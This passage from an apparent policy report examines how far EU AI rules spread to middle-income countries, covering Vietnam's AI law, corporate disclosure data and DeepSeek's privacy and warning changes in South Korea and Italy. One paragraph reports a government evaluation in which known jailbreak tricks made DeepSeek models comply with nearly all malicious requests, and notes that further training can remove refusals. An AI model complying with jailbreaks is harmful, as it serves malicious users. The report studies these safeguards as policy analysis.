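The trade pressure on record came from the United States and was for lighter rules. In May 2026 five American business groups wrote to the prime minister about Decree 142. Their letter, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), cited the two countries' October 2025 agreement to work on reducing trade barriers and suggested that burdensome AI rules went against its spirit. The groups asked for a grace period of 18 to 24 months for new systems and for permission to rely on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. They also wanted general-purpose models kept out of the high-risk category unless used for a high-risk purpose,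 and argued that systems which only support a human decision should not normally count as high-risk.

The list that followed six weeks later is mostly consistent with that last request, and it gave some new systems a grace period of a few months. The letter may have helped, but the idea had other possible sources. Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the ministry had opened consultation on the list in February, and EU law contains a narrower exemption for AI that only assists a human.

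Exporters may have lobbied ministers in private. On the public evidence, however, Vietnam's law is a legal transplant that the government chose for its own purposes, rather than a result of export compliance.

### Other middle-income countries

Few other middle-income countries have gone as far as Vietnam in regulating AI. Peru passed a short AI law in July 2023, well before the EU finished its own, and added detail in a September 2025 regulation that separates prohibited uses from high-risk ones. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, a few weeks before Vietnam's vote. In Brazil, the Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's version resembles the EU Act in its banned and high-risk categories but adds a right to payment for authors and artists whose work developers use to train AI.

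India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and they advise against a general AI law for now. India's software exports are far larger than Vietnam's, so if exporters' interests led governments to copy the AI Act, India would be more likely than Vietnam to have copied it. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how easily a government can get a law through parliament. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, but it is consistent with what FPT asked for.

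### Whether copying serves the country that copies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that EU-style AI rules burden firms in poorer countries. The argument is strongest for fixed costs. Suppose the documentation, testing and yearly review for one high-risk system cost $20,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in $200,000, but 0.1% for a company that takes in $20 million. A uniform rule can therefore favour large firms, many of them foreign.

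Trần wrote that Vietnam also lacked people who understood both algorithms and the law, and that many firms had neither good data nor procedures for managing it. Yet about 170,000 Vietnamese businesses, 18% of the total, were already using AI, according to an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that Trần cites. Firms new to AI very often start with a chatbot. The typical company under this law is therefore probably a small one with a medium-risk product and no staff who have written a risk file.

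Vietnam's drafters anticipated some of this. The law promises small firms help with the cost of assessment, as well as free templates, self-assessment tools and training. Firms may reuse the impact assessment they wrote under the data protection law. The high-risk list is narrow enough to exclude most start-ups. These measures answer much of the objection if the state delivers them, but the portal's delay gives some reason to doubt that it will.

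Supporters of copying can answer that people in poorer countries need protection from bad AI as much as Europeans do, and that market pressure will not provide it when the seller has no strict customers abroad. The syrup makers in India showed what can happen to buyers who depend on such sellers. A domestic law reaches every firm, and borrowing an existing structure saves a government years of drafting. But the EU has not yet applied its high-risk duties to anyone, so Vietnam copied a design whose costs and benefits nobody has measured. Vietnam also left out hiring and small loans, where people are quite likely to meet an automated decision.

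Easier access to the European market, the other common argument for copying, is a weaker reason for AI than it was for data protection, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. However closely Vietnam's law resembles the Act, a Vietnamese provider must complete the EU's own assessment and gets no formal credit for its Vietnamese documents. A Vietnamese testing body could certify products for Europe only if the EU and Vietnam signed an agreement allowing it. Vietnam's Decree 142 does accept equivalent international documents, so a German company can probably reuse much of its European file there.

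The benefit to Vietnamese exporters is more modest. Engineers who have kept logs and written risk files for the ministry in Hanoi will find it easier to prepare the European versions. Where Vietnamese and EU duties overlap, a firm must provide the safeguard in both markets, so it can no longer choose between extending the safeguard to home customers and selling them a separate version without it. The firm still has that choice where the duties do not overlap. For example, a company in Da Nang that sells hiring software to Germany and to Vietnamese factories will have to check the training data for bias in the German version, but may still decide not to do so in the Vietnamese one.

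## What companies outside the EU disclose about the EU AI Act

Software exporters like the company in Da Nang have to decide which parts of the AI Act to apply at home. In two studies from 2022, researchers tried to predict which rules in the draft Act companies would extend to customers outside Europe. The largest dataset on companies' responses since then comes from their public documents, which are better evidence of what firms promise than of the products they sell.

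### Two predictions from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted that companies would follow parts of the Act in other countries too, and that this was especially likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They built on Bradford's conditions and considered what raises the cost of a second version of an AI system (*K* in the decision rule).

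That cost depends on how early in development the two versions diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call changing a fundamental feature early on "early forking", after which the developer may have to maintain two technology stacks (the data, models and software behind a product). Suppose the Bangalore firm spends $400,000 a year on collecting data for its hiring program, $300,000 on training the model, $200,000 on testing it and $100,000 on the screens that recruiters use. If an EU duty affects only the screens, a second version costs an extra $100,000 a year. If the duty changes the training data, the firm has to collect data, train and test twice, which could cost an extra $900,000 a year.

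Having to split a product early in development discourages a firm from building separate EU and non-EU versions only if it would otherwise use one model everywhere. A lender that scores borrowers in Brazil and Germany probably needs different data for each country. Siegmann and Anderljung expected firms to be less likely to apply EU standards elsewhere for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets tend to be regional. They also cited an estimate that the duties for high-risk systems would cover only 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market.

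*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, predicted a more limited effect. It distinguishes international platforms from software built for one place or client. LinkedIn, for example, recommends job candidates using data from its whole network, so changing its models for Europe alone would be hard.

The analysis also covers a contractor that builds hiring systems for a multinational company, a situation closer to that of many exporters in middle-income countries. The contractor would make separate models for different jobs, languages and regions, and would probably follow the Act fully only for those used in the EU. It might keep logs for all of them, since the code is easy to reuse. But data cleaning, testing and human oversight take work for each model, and no regulator would check the ones used elsewhere.

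| Duty or product | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Particularly likely to spread for medical devices | Likely, because factories save money by using one process |
| Managing workers and hiring | Likely for some worker-management systems | Likely on international platforms, less so for local systems |
| Keeping logs | Likely | Possible even for local systems |
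| Accuracy and testing | Likely | Less likely for local systems |
| Human oversight | Not listed among the likeliest duties | Unlikely for many local systems, because of the cost |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Modest chance | Likely on websites, less so in phone apps |

The two predictions about accuracy and testing can both be true if large platforms use one model across countries and contractors build many models. The Brookings prediction is more relevant to the contractors, and it implies that their customers at home would get the logs but not the expensive safeguards.

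Developments since 2022 may have made separate models more common. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) argues that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for earlier digital services, partly because countries now want models trained on their own languages and cultures. If an Indonesian company trains a model only for Indonesian users, it has built a separate model from the start for reasons unrelated to EU law, and it would save nothing by applying the Act to that model.

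### About 96 companies out of 2,973

For *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company, collected data on how almost 3,000 companies govern AI. A language model read the companies' annual reports, policies and web pages, with instructions to record a practice only where a document clearly described it. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and 14 companies shared further information directly.

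13% of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the EU AI Act, 12% the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and 10% ISO/IEC standards on AI. A company could name several frameworks, but about three-quarters named only one.

According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article on the foundation's analysis of these data, 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The article gives the sample as 2,973 companies, one more than the main report. The percentages work out as follows:

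- 13% of 2,973 is about 386 companies that follow a framework;
- 53% of 386 is about 205 that cite the Act;
- 47% of 205 is about 96 that cite it from outside the EU.

Those 96 companies are about 3% of the sample. The main report gives the share following a framework as 28.7% in one place, which would more than double the result. That is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text says nearly nine in ten companies name no framework.

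Companies with headquarters outside the EU make up nearly half of those citing the Act, but at least 77% of the sample. About 4% of them cite it, compared with at least 16% of EU companies. According to Hajdari, the foundation describes the effect as visible and significant but "not yet broad-based".

### Regions and country income

The article also breaks down the non-EU companies by region. Combining its percentages with the main report's sample sizes gives approximate rates.

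| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Companies citing the Act | Share citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At most 676 | About 109 | At least 16% |
| North America | 600 | About 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | About 27 | 2% |
| UK, Switzerland, Norway and the rest of non-EU Europe | At least 126 | About 23 | Unknown |
| Latin America, Africa and Australasia | 291 | About 8 | 3% |

The last row is the total minus the other regions, so rounding could change it by several companies. Hajdari reports a "citation rate" of roughly 28% for Asia, but this must be Asia's share of the non-EU companies that cite the Act. If 28% of the Asian companies in the sample cited it, that would be about 358 companies, more than the worldwide total of 205.

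Neither publication sorts the citing companies by country income, but the regional numbers give a rough upper limit of about 35 from middle-income countries. That limit counts every citing company in Asia, Latin America, Africa and Australasia. The real number is probably much lower, since Asia includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The foundation aimed to take about 40% of its sample, or some 1,190 companies, from emerging and frontier markets. Thirty-five companies would be about 3% of those 1,190, although the foundation's market categories do not match the World Bank's income groups exactly.

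Company size may explain part of the gap between regions. Half of the smallest companies in the sample, those worth less than $2 billion, are in Asia, while 45% of the largest, worth at least $50 billion, are in North America. Large companies tend to publish more about AI. About 60% of the largest reported having an AI strategy, compared with 33% of the smallest.

All these companies are large compared with a start-up. Within each sector, the foundation gave priority to the biggest companies by market value and number of employees, then adjusted the sample for region and added companies that investors nominated. The sample therefore mostly leaves out small private software exporters, the firms most likely to face a hard choice about the cost of a second version. The share of all companies in middle-income countries that cite the Act is presumably well below the share in this sample.

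Latin American companies were more likely than most to say they used AI in human resources, with about 23% doing so, or roughly 35 of the 150 in the sample. At most about eight Latin American companies cited the Act, so most of those 35 did not, even though the Act treats hiring and many uses of AI to manage workers as high-risk. Some of their tools may do things the Act does not cover, such as recommending training courses. The Act also does not apply to a Brazilian company that screens Brazilian applicants only for jobs in Brazil. Still, the result fits the explanation that companies mostly cite the Act where they have European business.

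### Whether the citations are voluntary

A company based outside the EU may have customers inside it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes foreign companies that adopt the Act voluntarily from those that it binds directly. Only the voluntary adopters are evidence that the Act's influence extends beyond its legal reach, but the foundation's numbers combine the two groups.

The difference matters most for the United States, which accounts for 35% of the non-EU companies citing the Act. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, describes American firms as the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU and notes that the Act binds them. When one of these firms cites the Act, it may only be acknowledging a law it has to obey. Hajdari first says that nearly half of the citing companies have "no legal obligation" to follow the Act, but later explains,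 correctly, that it can also bind companies outside the EU, which removes the basis for the first claim.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also suggest that the Act's popularity shows companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. This interpretation is reasonable, but it weakens the case that these companies chose the Act freely.

Readers can't tell from a citation of the Act, just as they can't from a certificate, which customers benefit. An Indian software company that writes in its annual report that its AI governance "aligns with the EU AI Act" may test every client's system for bias, may test only its German clients' systems, or may only have asked a committee to prepare. A language model processing the report would record the same citation in all three cases.

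Many of the companies that cited the Act were probably preparing to comply with it. The data are from 2025, before the EU delayed the high-risk duties, so a company that cited those duties was describing a plan that it may since have postponed.

The British telecommunications company Vodafone discloses a little more about its practice in different countries. According to a case study by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, its global privacy policy follows local law and sets a baseline for countries that have no equivalent law. The policy extends European protections only partially, because customers in countries with weak rules get the baseline, which may be less than Europeans get. It concerns privacy rather than the AI Act, and the foundation did not independently verify Vodafone's account.

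The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that companies may follow the Act worldwide because separate systems of AI governance would be complex, risky and inefficient. But it also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. Large websites likewise change their tracking only for European users, and the foundation's data doesn't rule out companies doing the same with AI.

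### What companies say they do

Only 12.4% of all the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. Hajdari describes this as requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, which is a stricter standard. An engineer who checks a hiring program's error rate once a month is overseeing the system, even if nobody reviews the applicants it rejects. The share of companies that require someone to review each decision is therefore probably lower than 12.4%.

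Companies also rarely disclose other practices that the Act encourages or will require. About 9% of the companies reported controls against bias, and only 2% of those, or about five companies worldwide, said these included an outside audit. Only 2.7% of the companies reported keeping a formal register of their AI models. Without one, a large company may not know which of its systems are high-risk.

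These percentages cover only what companies publish, so the share that have safeguards may be higher. A bank in São Paulo may test its models carefully and never mention it publicly. Firms that work mainly for other businesses may describe their safeguards in confidential contracts instead of annual reports.

Between 19% and 23% of companies in the UK and the rest of Europe reported policies to protect workers from AI's harmful effects, compared with between 7% and 9% in Latin America, Africa and Asia. This gap is larger than one would expect if many companies elsewhere had adopted European practice, though differences in company size probably account for some of it.

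Companies that cite the Act tend to have better basic governance, such as a clear AI strategy and board oversight. According to Hajdari, the non-EU companies that cite it do better on these points than the EU ones. However, the Act may not be the cause. Almost 70% of the non-EU companies that cite it are in information technology, communications or finance. Companies in these sectors use more AI and get more scrutiny, so they would probably have better governance even without the Act.

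Among EU companies, 49.4% offer workers reskilling or courses on AI, compared with 40.6% of non-EU companies. If these percentages refer to the roughly 109 EU and 96 non-EU companies that cite the Act, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a firmer commitment than mentioning the Act in an annual report. The code, published in July 2025, offers guidelines on transparency, copyright and safety to help developers show they meet their legal duties. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a developer ignores the rules.

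Forrester's *The Clock Didn’t Stop* names OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral as signatories of the code. Hajdari adds that Microsoft, Google and xAI have aligned with at least parts of it, motivated by the prospect of continued access to the European market. All of these companies are from high-income countries, but they are only examples, so Chinese, Indian or Brazilian developers may also have signed.

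If a company in one of these countries signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that would be stronger evidence that safety norms are spreading than a citation of the AI Act in its disclosures. Developers do much of their safety work on the model itself, and customers at home and abroad may use the same model. But the code is not meant for most AI firms in middle-income countries, because they build products on other companies' models.

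Signing the code did not guarantee good practice even in Europe. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that some companies had released only a paragraph or two about their data, and it questions whether some large developers were willing to keep the promises they had made by signing. The article was published before the Commission could enforce the duty to summarise training content, so companies faced no penalty yet and may have seen little reason to publish more.

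### Asking developers directly

The available surveys cover mainly rich countries and do not ask whether companies make one version of a product for all markets or a separate one for the EU. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes surveys by the App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones. The group wants lighter rules and so has an interest in this result, and the delays do not show what customers in other countries received.

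FII Institute's opinion article *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* cites a more directly relevant survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. A third of the developers in the EU and UK said they had removed features to comply with regulation. The article does not specify whether they removed the features everywhere, which would extend the European rule to other customers, or only in Europe, which would separate the markets. It also reports that the largest provider of open-source models held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk. This partial withdrawal from the stricter market left the product unchanged for everyone else.

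There seems to be no published survey of whether AI developers in India, Brazil, Southeast Asia or Africa make separate versions of their systems for Europe. Such a survey would need to cover each of the Act's duties separately, because a firm may meet only some of them for its customers at home.

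## DeepSeek and other AI products that change from country to country

No survey covers this question, but regulators in South Korea and Italy have left detailed records of what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, changed for them. DeepSeek was founded in Hangzhou in 2023 and reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when its R1 model made it known worldwide in January 2025. Authorities in both countries soon demanded changes to its chatbot. They acted under privacy and consumer law, since most of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply. Their cases help show which changes a foreign authority can get from an AI developer in a middle-income country, and whether users in other countries get them too.

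### Where a safeguard can sit

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller a two-year-old can take. The developer may have trained the model to answer cautiously, which builds the caution into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer may run a separate program that reads each answer and blocks dangerous ones, or put a warning on the screen. Or it may only tell users in its terms of use not to treat the answers as medical advice.

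| Where the safeguard sits | What it takes to vary it by country | What happens when someone else runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Training and maintaining a second model | It stays, but further training can weaken it |
| Filter around the model | Changing a setting | It is gone unless the new operator adds one |
| App or website | Showing a different screen | It is gone |
| Legal terms | Adding a clause | The developer's terms of service no longer apply |

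In the decision rule from the first section, the cost of a second version (*K*) is large only for the trained model. Firms can vary the other safeguards by country as easily as websites that check a visitor's location vary their trackers and banners.

A developer that uses the same model everywhere may still protect users in some countries less than in others. If it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests using mostly English examples, the model may refuse less reliably in Javanese. The safeguard would then reach Indonesia but protect people there less.

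### South Korea's demands

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), asked the company what data it collected and where it sent them. On 31 January, DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study of how regulators responded to the company (Christakis and Raj, 2026). On 15 February, it removed the app from Korean app stores at the PIPC's request, though existing users could keep using it.

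The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers. One of these companies, Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the full text of what people typed. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services for security and to improve the app, but the PIPC saw no need for it to send the prompts.

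| What the PIPC wanted | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| A legal basis for sending data abroad | Named four foreign recipients and told Korean users that they could refuse |
| Deletion of the prompts already sent to Volcano | Blocked new transfers on 10 April, but the PIPC had not verified the deletion when the app returned |
| A privacy policy in Korean | Published one, with a separate clause for Korea |
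| A choice about training | Added a switch on 17 March that keeps a user's prompts out of AI training |
| Protection of children's data | Introduced age checks and excluded children under 14 |

The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described this as partial acceptance of the recommendations, because the deletion was still unconfirmed. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is treated as if it had received a formal order and must report its progress within 60 days. The Asia Business Daily also reported that the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks.

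Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. But the commission issued the finding during the final of a competition for good public administration, so the entry is weak evidence that anyone had confirmed the deletion by then.

The PIPC's findings concern Korean users, so they do not show whether DeepSeek also stopped sending Volcano prompts from users in India or Brazil.

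### Italy's privacy order

On 28 January 2025 the Italian privacy authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The Garante found that Italians could still use the website and that people who had already registered still had access. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It also objected that the privacy policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data and did not adequately inform people of their rights.

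DeepSeek removed its app from the app stores but kept serving Italians through its website. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj. Yet on 10 December 2025, officials at another Italian authority questioned the chatbot and got answers.

DeepSeek added a clause for the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK to a version of its privacy policy dated 14 February 2025. It did not appoint a representative in the EU until 28 May, a week after the Greek privacy authority ordered it to. The GDPR requires this of most foreign firms that serve people in the EU but have no office there. By then several European regulators had opened inquiries, so the Italian order was only part of the pressure.

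### Italy's warnings about false answers

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek over hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots make. DeepSeek displayed the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only" under the chat box, in English even to people writing in Italian. The authority suspected that this notice did not warn users adequately.

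DeepSeek did not acknowledge the authority's first letter, but by September it had hired lawyers in Milan and offered changes. On 16 December the authority made these commitments binding and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law (AGCM, 2025). It gave the company 120 days to report that it had made the changes. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days.

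The company's own filing, DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), specifies what triggers each change.

| What DeepSeek promised | Where it sits | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent warning under the chat box to check every answer | App | Anyone who writes in Italian, in any country |
| An extra warning below answers on medicine, law or finance | App | Anyone who writes in Italian, in any country |
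| Terms of use in Italian | Legal terms | Users whose internet address is in Italy |
| Fewer hallucinations | Trained model and its search tool | Potentially every user |

An Italian living in São Paulo would therefore see the new warnings, although Brazil had demanded nothing. A Brazilian neighbor who writes in Portuguese is not promised them. A Portuguese speaker visiting Rome would get the terms of use in Italian, but might not get a warning she could read.

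The promise to reduce hallucinations could help people in other countries more than the other three promises, because DeepSeek proposed to filter its training data and penalise false answers during training. AGCM welcomed this as an attempt to deal with the problem at its root. But the published filing contains no target, no starting error rate and no test of progress. It also describes several of the steps, including the penalties, as already done. Every chatbot developer has a commercial reason to reduce false answers, so DeepSeek may have promised AGCM something it was going to do anyway.

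DeepSeek also agreed to run workshops on Italian consumer law for the business units concerned. Such training could lead to internalisation if staff began to check new products for misleading claims without a regulator asking. There is no public evidence yet on whether they do.

On 30 April 2026, Italy's competition authority (AGCM) reported in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* that permanent warnings in Italian had been added below the chat windows. The statement gave no measurements of the hallucinations themselves.

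DeepSeek's commitments in Italy add Italian text around a model that it also offers elsewhere. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) calls the result the first country-specific version of the chatbot, which could suggest that Italians have their own model. The authority's decision refers more narrowly to the first national customisation of the website. South Korea had already obtained its own privacy clause eight months earlier.

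The same statement covers two other companies, the French developer Mistral and Scaleup Yazilim, the Turkish firm behind the NOVA AI app. Turkey is an upper-middle-income country, and NOVA AI is closer than DeepSeek to what most AI firms in such countries make. The app gives users access to several chatbots in one place and does not process their answers. Scaleup agreed to warn Italians about hallucinations and to make clear that the app only provides access. A firm that does not train the models it offers has little control over their weights. It has to put its own safeguards in the app, the terms or a filter, all of which are easy to vary by country.

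### What users in other countries received

DeepSeek's privacy policy, updated in February (DeepSeek, 2026), still has a special clause for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. The clause sets out a legal basis for each use of data, lists users' rights and names a representative who handles requests from the EU and the UK. Under the main text, everyone else has whatever rights they may have "depending on where you live". A user in Nairobi or Manila therefore has to rely on local law and can't send requests to the European representative. DeepSeek achieved this separation by adding only a few paragraphs to its policy.

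The clauses for Europe and South Korea do not cover users in China either. Those users may have similar rights under China's data protection law, in force since 2021, but those rights would not come from DeepSeek's dealings with South Korean or Italian authorities.

The opt-out from AI training is a more promising case. When DeepSeek revised its policy in February 2025, it added the European terms but no opt-out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. South Korea got the opt-out in March. In January 2026, Christakis and Raj wrote that the European version still lacked it. Yet according to DeepSeek's English terms of use (2026), updated on 27 March, users can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and the terms do not limit this to any country.

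If the setting works everywhere, DeepSeek has extended a safeguard that a foreign regulator demanded. The terms alone can't prove this, because they also allow features to vary between jurisdictions. DeepSeek may also have added the setting to catch up with OpenAI rather than because of South Korea, since OpenAI had introduced an opt-out for ChatGPT after the Garante temporarily banned it in 2023.

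The decision rule may explain why a developer would extend this safeguard but keep the European clause separate. Most people never change a default setting. If 3% of users outside South Korea turned off training, DeepSeek could still train on the conversations of the other 97%, so it would lose little by offering the switch. By contrast, answering legal requests takes staff time, and the number of requests could grow with every country added.

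The same terms warn all users that answers may contain errors and should not be treated as professional advice. Anyone who read the English terms could therefore learn much of what the AGCM wanted Italians to know. Italians gained a clear warning in their own language, in a place where they would see it.

DeepSeek's terms also forbid users to remove the labels that mark content as AI-generated. China has required such labels since September 2025, so this safeguard may have spread from DeepSeek's home law to its foreign users, the reverse of what the Brussels effect predicts.

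One clause resembles the human oversight that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Anyone, in any country, who uses DeepSeek's output for important decisions about people, such as credit or employment, must have a human review it. If the bank in Hanoi used DeepSeek's service to score loan applicants, its contract would require a review that Vietnam's data protection law does not. But the clause makes the bank solely liable, and DeepSeek has no obvious way to know whether a loan officer read the file. DeepSeek can impose this duty worldwide at no cost, and unless someone checks the reviews, the result may be only paper compliance.

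### What DeepSeek did not change

In February 2026 DeepSeek was still storing users' data in China, including Europeans' data, which had been one of the main objections in Europe. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, considered the storage a breach of the GDPR's security rules. In May 2025 Berlin's privacy commissioner asked the company to either stop unlawfully sending data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it, or remove its apps from German app stores. When DeepSeek did not comply, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both left it in their German stores.

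The legal position is less clear than the commissioner suggested. Christakis argues that the GDPR's rules on transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from a user in Europe, and he cites guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators. The company would still have to keep the data secure and have a lawful reason for using it.

DeepSeek's choices are consistent with the costs of maintaining separate versions for different countries. It translated documents, added clauses and installed a switch, all of which are cheap. It did not store Europeans' data outside China, which would have required servers, staff and contracts elsewhere.

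DeepSeek cooperated much more readily in Seoul than in Rome, and cost does not explain the difference. Christakis and Raj suggest that the company feared the Korean regulator more, which had previously ordered the destruction of AI models built on unlawfully obtained data. South Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek as a market than any single European country. They acknowledge a kinder explanation too, that a small start-up could not deal with a dozen regulators at once.

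Market size gave European regulators less leverage than Bradford's theory suggests. DeepSeek told the AGCM that its chatbot was free and that it did not advertise in Italy, so losing Italian users would have cost it little immediate income. It also had many users elsewhere. Microsoft research cited by Christakis and Raj put its market share at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. A free chatbot provider that loses access to Europe may lose mainly users' attention and training data, rather than the sales a carmaker would lose.

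### Models that run without the developer

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a company in Jakarta can download one and run it on its own computers. The downloaded model does not include the Italian warnings, the Korean privacy clause or the training switch. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not even cover apps that other developers build on its online platform. DeepSeek leaves those developers to tell users how their data is handled.

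This can improve privacy. If the company in Jakarta runs the model locally, its customers' prompts don't have to be sent to China, which avoids the problem that concerned the Korean and European regulators. The customers' privacy then depends on how well the Jakarta company protects their data and whether Indonesian law requires it to.

Protection against other risks depends entirely on what the developer put into the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek models on its own machines and published the results in October 2025. When testers used 17 well-known tricks for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% to 100% of openly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. The American government has an interest in how Chinese models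 compare with American ones, and DeepSeek has had time to improve its models since. But running the models on the center's own machines was a sound way to test the weights, because tests on DeepSeek's website would also have measured the site's filters.

A weakness in the weights therefore reaches users in every country, just as a trained safeguard does. To protect people who use downloaded copies, a regulator would have to influence the training. The Korean demands did not do that, apart from letting people keep their prompts out of the training data. The Italian commitment on hallucinations was too vague to check.

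A developer can also leave dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of the training data. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could train the model on the missing material, but that would probably take more work than training away a refusal, because a model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge.

### Conditions set by middle-income governments

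Middle-income countries can set their own safeguards rather than wait for those a developer built for other countries. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, proposed hosting DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers after security checks, so that Indian developers could use it without sending data to China. Two lawyers went further and asked the Delhi High Court in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek. In October the court asked how the government planned to deal with the platform's security and privacy risks.

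Hosting a model domestically lets a government control the filter, the app and where data is stored. India, for example, could require a warning in Hindi or block certain answers without asking DeepSeek. These controls cannot make the model itself more truthful, although an Indian developer could train it further.

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines took action over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI. In this case middle-income governments made the demands, and a developer from a rich country had to respond. A developer can restrict image requests by changing a filter or the app, so it can apply the restriction only in countries that insist on it. Countries that make no such demand may not get the same protection.
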